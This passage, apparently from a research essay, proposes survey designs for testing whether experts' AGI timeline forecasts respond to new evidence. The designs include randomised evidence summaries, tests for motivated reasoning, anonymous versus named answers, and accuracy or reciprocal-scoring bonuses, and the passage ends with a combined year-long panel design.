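Some of the 30 unchanged estimates may reflect accurate predictions rather than resistance, since anyone who predicted the trial correctly had little reason to change. Six of the 15 most accurate forecasters (40%) lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50 (40%). The less accurate forecasters had more reason to be surprised, yet they were no more likely to lower their estimates. That is hard to explain if everyone was responding only to the gap between their prediction and the result, though the groups are small and their changes may have differed in size. The forecasters also saw each other's predictions before the second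 survey, so some may have been moving towards the group. Parry and colleagues do not compare the change each person promised with the change they made.

In the institute's earlier biosecurity survey, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI then matched them, yet when Parry and colleagues first asked their own respondents about a nearly identical outbreak, the median was again 0.3%.

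Many things could explain the missing increase. The respondents were not the same group, and some may have thought a test score less important once they saw it. AI companies' safeguards could also have offset any increase, since the earlier experts thought that such measures, together with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could cancel most of the risk from AI. Surveying the original 68 respondents again would rule out the change in respondents as an explanation.

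### Showing new evidence to a random half

Organisers can give a randomly chosen half of their respondents a short summary of recent results before asking everyone for a timeline forecast. Because the split is random, a difference between the two groups' forecasts should come from the summary. If people who read it give earlier dates, the others' forecasts probably left out relevant evidence. If it makes no difference, respondents may have already known the results, considered them unimportant or resisted them, so the design works best when the survey also asks what respondents already knew.

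Respondents may also change their estimates because they guess what the researchers want. Giving the other half a summary of unrelated technical news would help to measure this, since any change it causes can't come from learning about timelines.

Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about. The readings did not significantly change their beliefs, but only about 28 people read each passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages were also mostly arguments, and experts might respond more to new results.

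OpenAI announced o3 while the survey for AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) was open, so answers from before and after the announcement can be compared, though respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. People who answer a survey in its first week may be keener on AI than those who answer in its last, so the groups might have given different forecasts even without the announcement.

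The organisers also need to measure belief in a forecast separately from worry about it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which researchers told members of the public that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given an early date were not significantly more alarmed. They may have disbelieved the date or believed it without worrying, and asking only about worry can't show which.

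### Welcome and unwelcome evidence of equal strength

Organisers can look for motivated reasoning by showing respondents two equally strong reports, one favouring an earlier date and the other a later one. Someone who has publicly predicted AGI by 2030 would presumably prefer the report favouring the earlier date. If respondents consistently change their estimates more in response to reports they welcome, self-interest or reputation may be affecting their judgment.

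Equally strong evidence for and against a forecast can justify shifts of different sizes in percentage points. An unbiased respondent at 20% would rise 13 points, to 33%, on evidence that doubles the odds, and fall 9 points, to 11%, on evidence that halves them.

Surveys should compare forecasters who start from similar probabilities, because starting positions also affect how people respond to news. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes a neutral experiment in which 377 people judged whether faces belonged to someone over 21, then saw an AI system's opinion. People who were already nearly certain hardly moved when the AI agreed with them and moved most when it disagreed, whether or not the researchers told them how accurate the AI was. An AI sceptic who ignores welcome news and reacts to unwelcome news could therefore be showing this pattern rather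 than fairness.

Honest doubts about a report's method can also look like bias, so organisers should ask respondents to rate the method before revealing the result. Organisers could also record how confident people are in their starting forecast, as the experimenters did in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024). Someone with years of evidence behind a forecast should change it less than someone who is guessing.

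Laboratory researchers can control which news is welcome. *Belief updating*, for example, made one of two possible answers more profitable for some participants. None of the AI timeline surveys described so far has used this design, and no one can randomly assign an AI expert a career or a public reputation. Laboratory results also conflict. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found that people reacted very differently to good and bad news, but notes that earlier studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect.

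### Anonymous answers and guesses about peers

If experts fear for their reputation, they should answer differently when nobody can identify them. Organisers can test this by recruiting experts who agree to being either named or anonymous, then randomly assigning them to one of the two groups. If experts knew their group before agreeing, the most nervous could drop out of the named one. A difference between the groups' forecasts could reflect reputational pressure, but also named experts taking more care. Comparing how long each group spends and how well it answers factual questions would help to separate these effects.

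Comparing anonymous forecasts with named ones can catch people who hide their real opinion, but not motivated reasoners, who will give the same date either way. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have made AI forecasts using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their anonymous answers over several rounds. Without a matching named group, those studies can't show what anonymity changed.

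Experts' guesses about their colleagues' views can also suggest whether people are hiding their own. If people hide unpopular views, everyone will underestimate how common those views are. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it was that someone would create a computer system capable of subjective experience by 2040, and asked each to predict the median answer of their own expert group.

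| Group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts' 18-point error was statistically significant. Caviola and Saad point out that social pressure against predicting digital minds soon could explain it. But participants may also have thought they had better information than their colleagues, or judged the wider field correctly without realising that this survey had attracted people who took digital minds seriously. The forecasters erred in the opposite direction, but there were only seven of them.

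The question was not about AGI, and a larger survey would give a better test. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed more than 500 AI researchers as well as the public, also asks respondents to predict group medians. A survey that included such questions and randomly assigned people to answer by name or anonymously would show whether they conceal the views that their colleagues underestimate.

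### Paying for accuracy and for predicting peers

Organisers can randomly promise some respondents a bonus based on their Brier scores. If paid respondents give earlier dates for milestones due within a year, the unpaid answers may have been careless or self-protective. Payment alone can't show which, because it encourages people both to answer honestly and to look up the news. A lack of effect wouldn't rule out self-protection, since a $100 bonus is worth much less than a professional reputation.

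Badly designed rewards can make forecasts more stale. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that some scoring systems reward people for copying the crowd's forecast on as many questions as possible. These people seldom update their answers, so the crowd forecast comes to include many outdated copies of its earlier values.

For questions about 2060 or 2100, accuracy bonuses would arrive too late. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a substitute that the institute used in its 2022 tournament. Organisers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it too.

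Rewarding forecasters for agreement can also produce less helpful outcomes that are stable. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They could all research the question carefully and say 500 million, but they could also all say 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster known to work hard can remove the low-effort outcomes, provided that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

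The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win bonuses for accuracy, one for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and one by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts, and both beat the lottery group. When the researchers scored the full ranges, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the one rewarded for matching.

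However, the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy prizes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies this setup as closer to scoring people against a reliable proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. On a question about 2100, neither group's forecasts can yet be checked against an outcome.

Conformity is the main danger for timelines. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 but expects the other group's median to be 30%. If they care about the truth with weight *a* and about the prize with weight *b*, and dislike squared errors in both, their best answer is

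(*a* × 60% + *b* × 30%) / (*a* + *b*)

If *b* is three times as large as *a*, they should say 37.5%. If the members of a group all expect one another to keep an old date, they will therefore earn rewards for keeping it, even if most of them privately think it is wrong.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, partly so that forecasters don't suppress information they think others lack. If each of 50 people on a rival team independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams therefore weaken the incentive to hide facts, but they give someone with an unusual prior no reason to reveal it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends supplementing accuracy scores with peer prediction. For timelines, organisers should ask separately for each respondent's own probability and exclude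 that probability from the peer-prediction prize.

### A practical combined design

An existing panel such as LEAP could combine most of these methods over about a year.

1. Each respondent gives a probability of AGI by several fixed years, and guesses the current record on two or three benchmarks. The organisers then reveal the records and ask for the probabilities again.
2. Respondents consider three milestones due within the year, including at least one that would justify later dates. For each, they give its probability, their AGI forecasts if it is met or missed, and anything that would make them discount the result. Bonuses depend only on the milestone probabilities, which the organisers can score. Respondents predict the panel's median in a separate question.
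3. Two weeks later, a random third of the panel answers the AGI question again, to measure noise.
4. After an independent judge has ruled on a milestone, everyone updates their forecast. The organisers randomly decide who sees a summary of the result, who sees their earlier promise and whose answer they will publish by name.
5. Respondents who miss their promised forecast by more than the usual noise receive the follow-up questions about forgetting, reinterpretation and other news.

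The organisers can use milestones that others produce. The Forecasting Research Institute attached a survey to Active Site's trial, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). The co-author found the advance predictions very useful for interpreting the result. However, AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial, so respondents could reasonably discount a result about older ones. The organisers should ask respondents in advance how much they would discount a delayed result.

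The panel would have to be much larger than METR's pilot. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, comparing two halves of an 18-person group would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. With the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered LEAP's impact question twice, the threshold would fall to about 3.5 points. Testing whether publishing names matters more after unwelcome news than after welcome news means comparing two differences, so even with 264 people, the effect would have to be about 7 points to be reliably detected.
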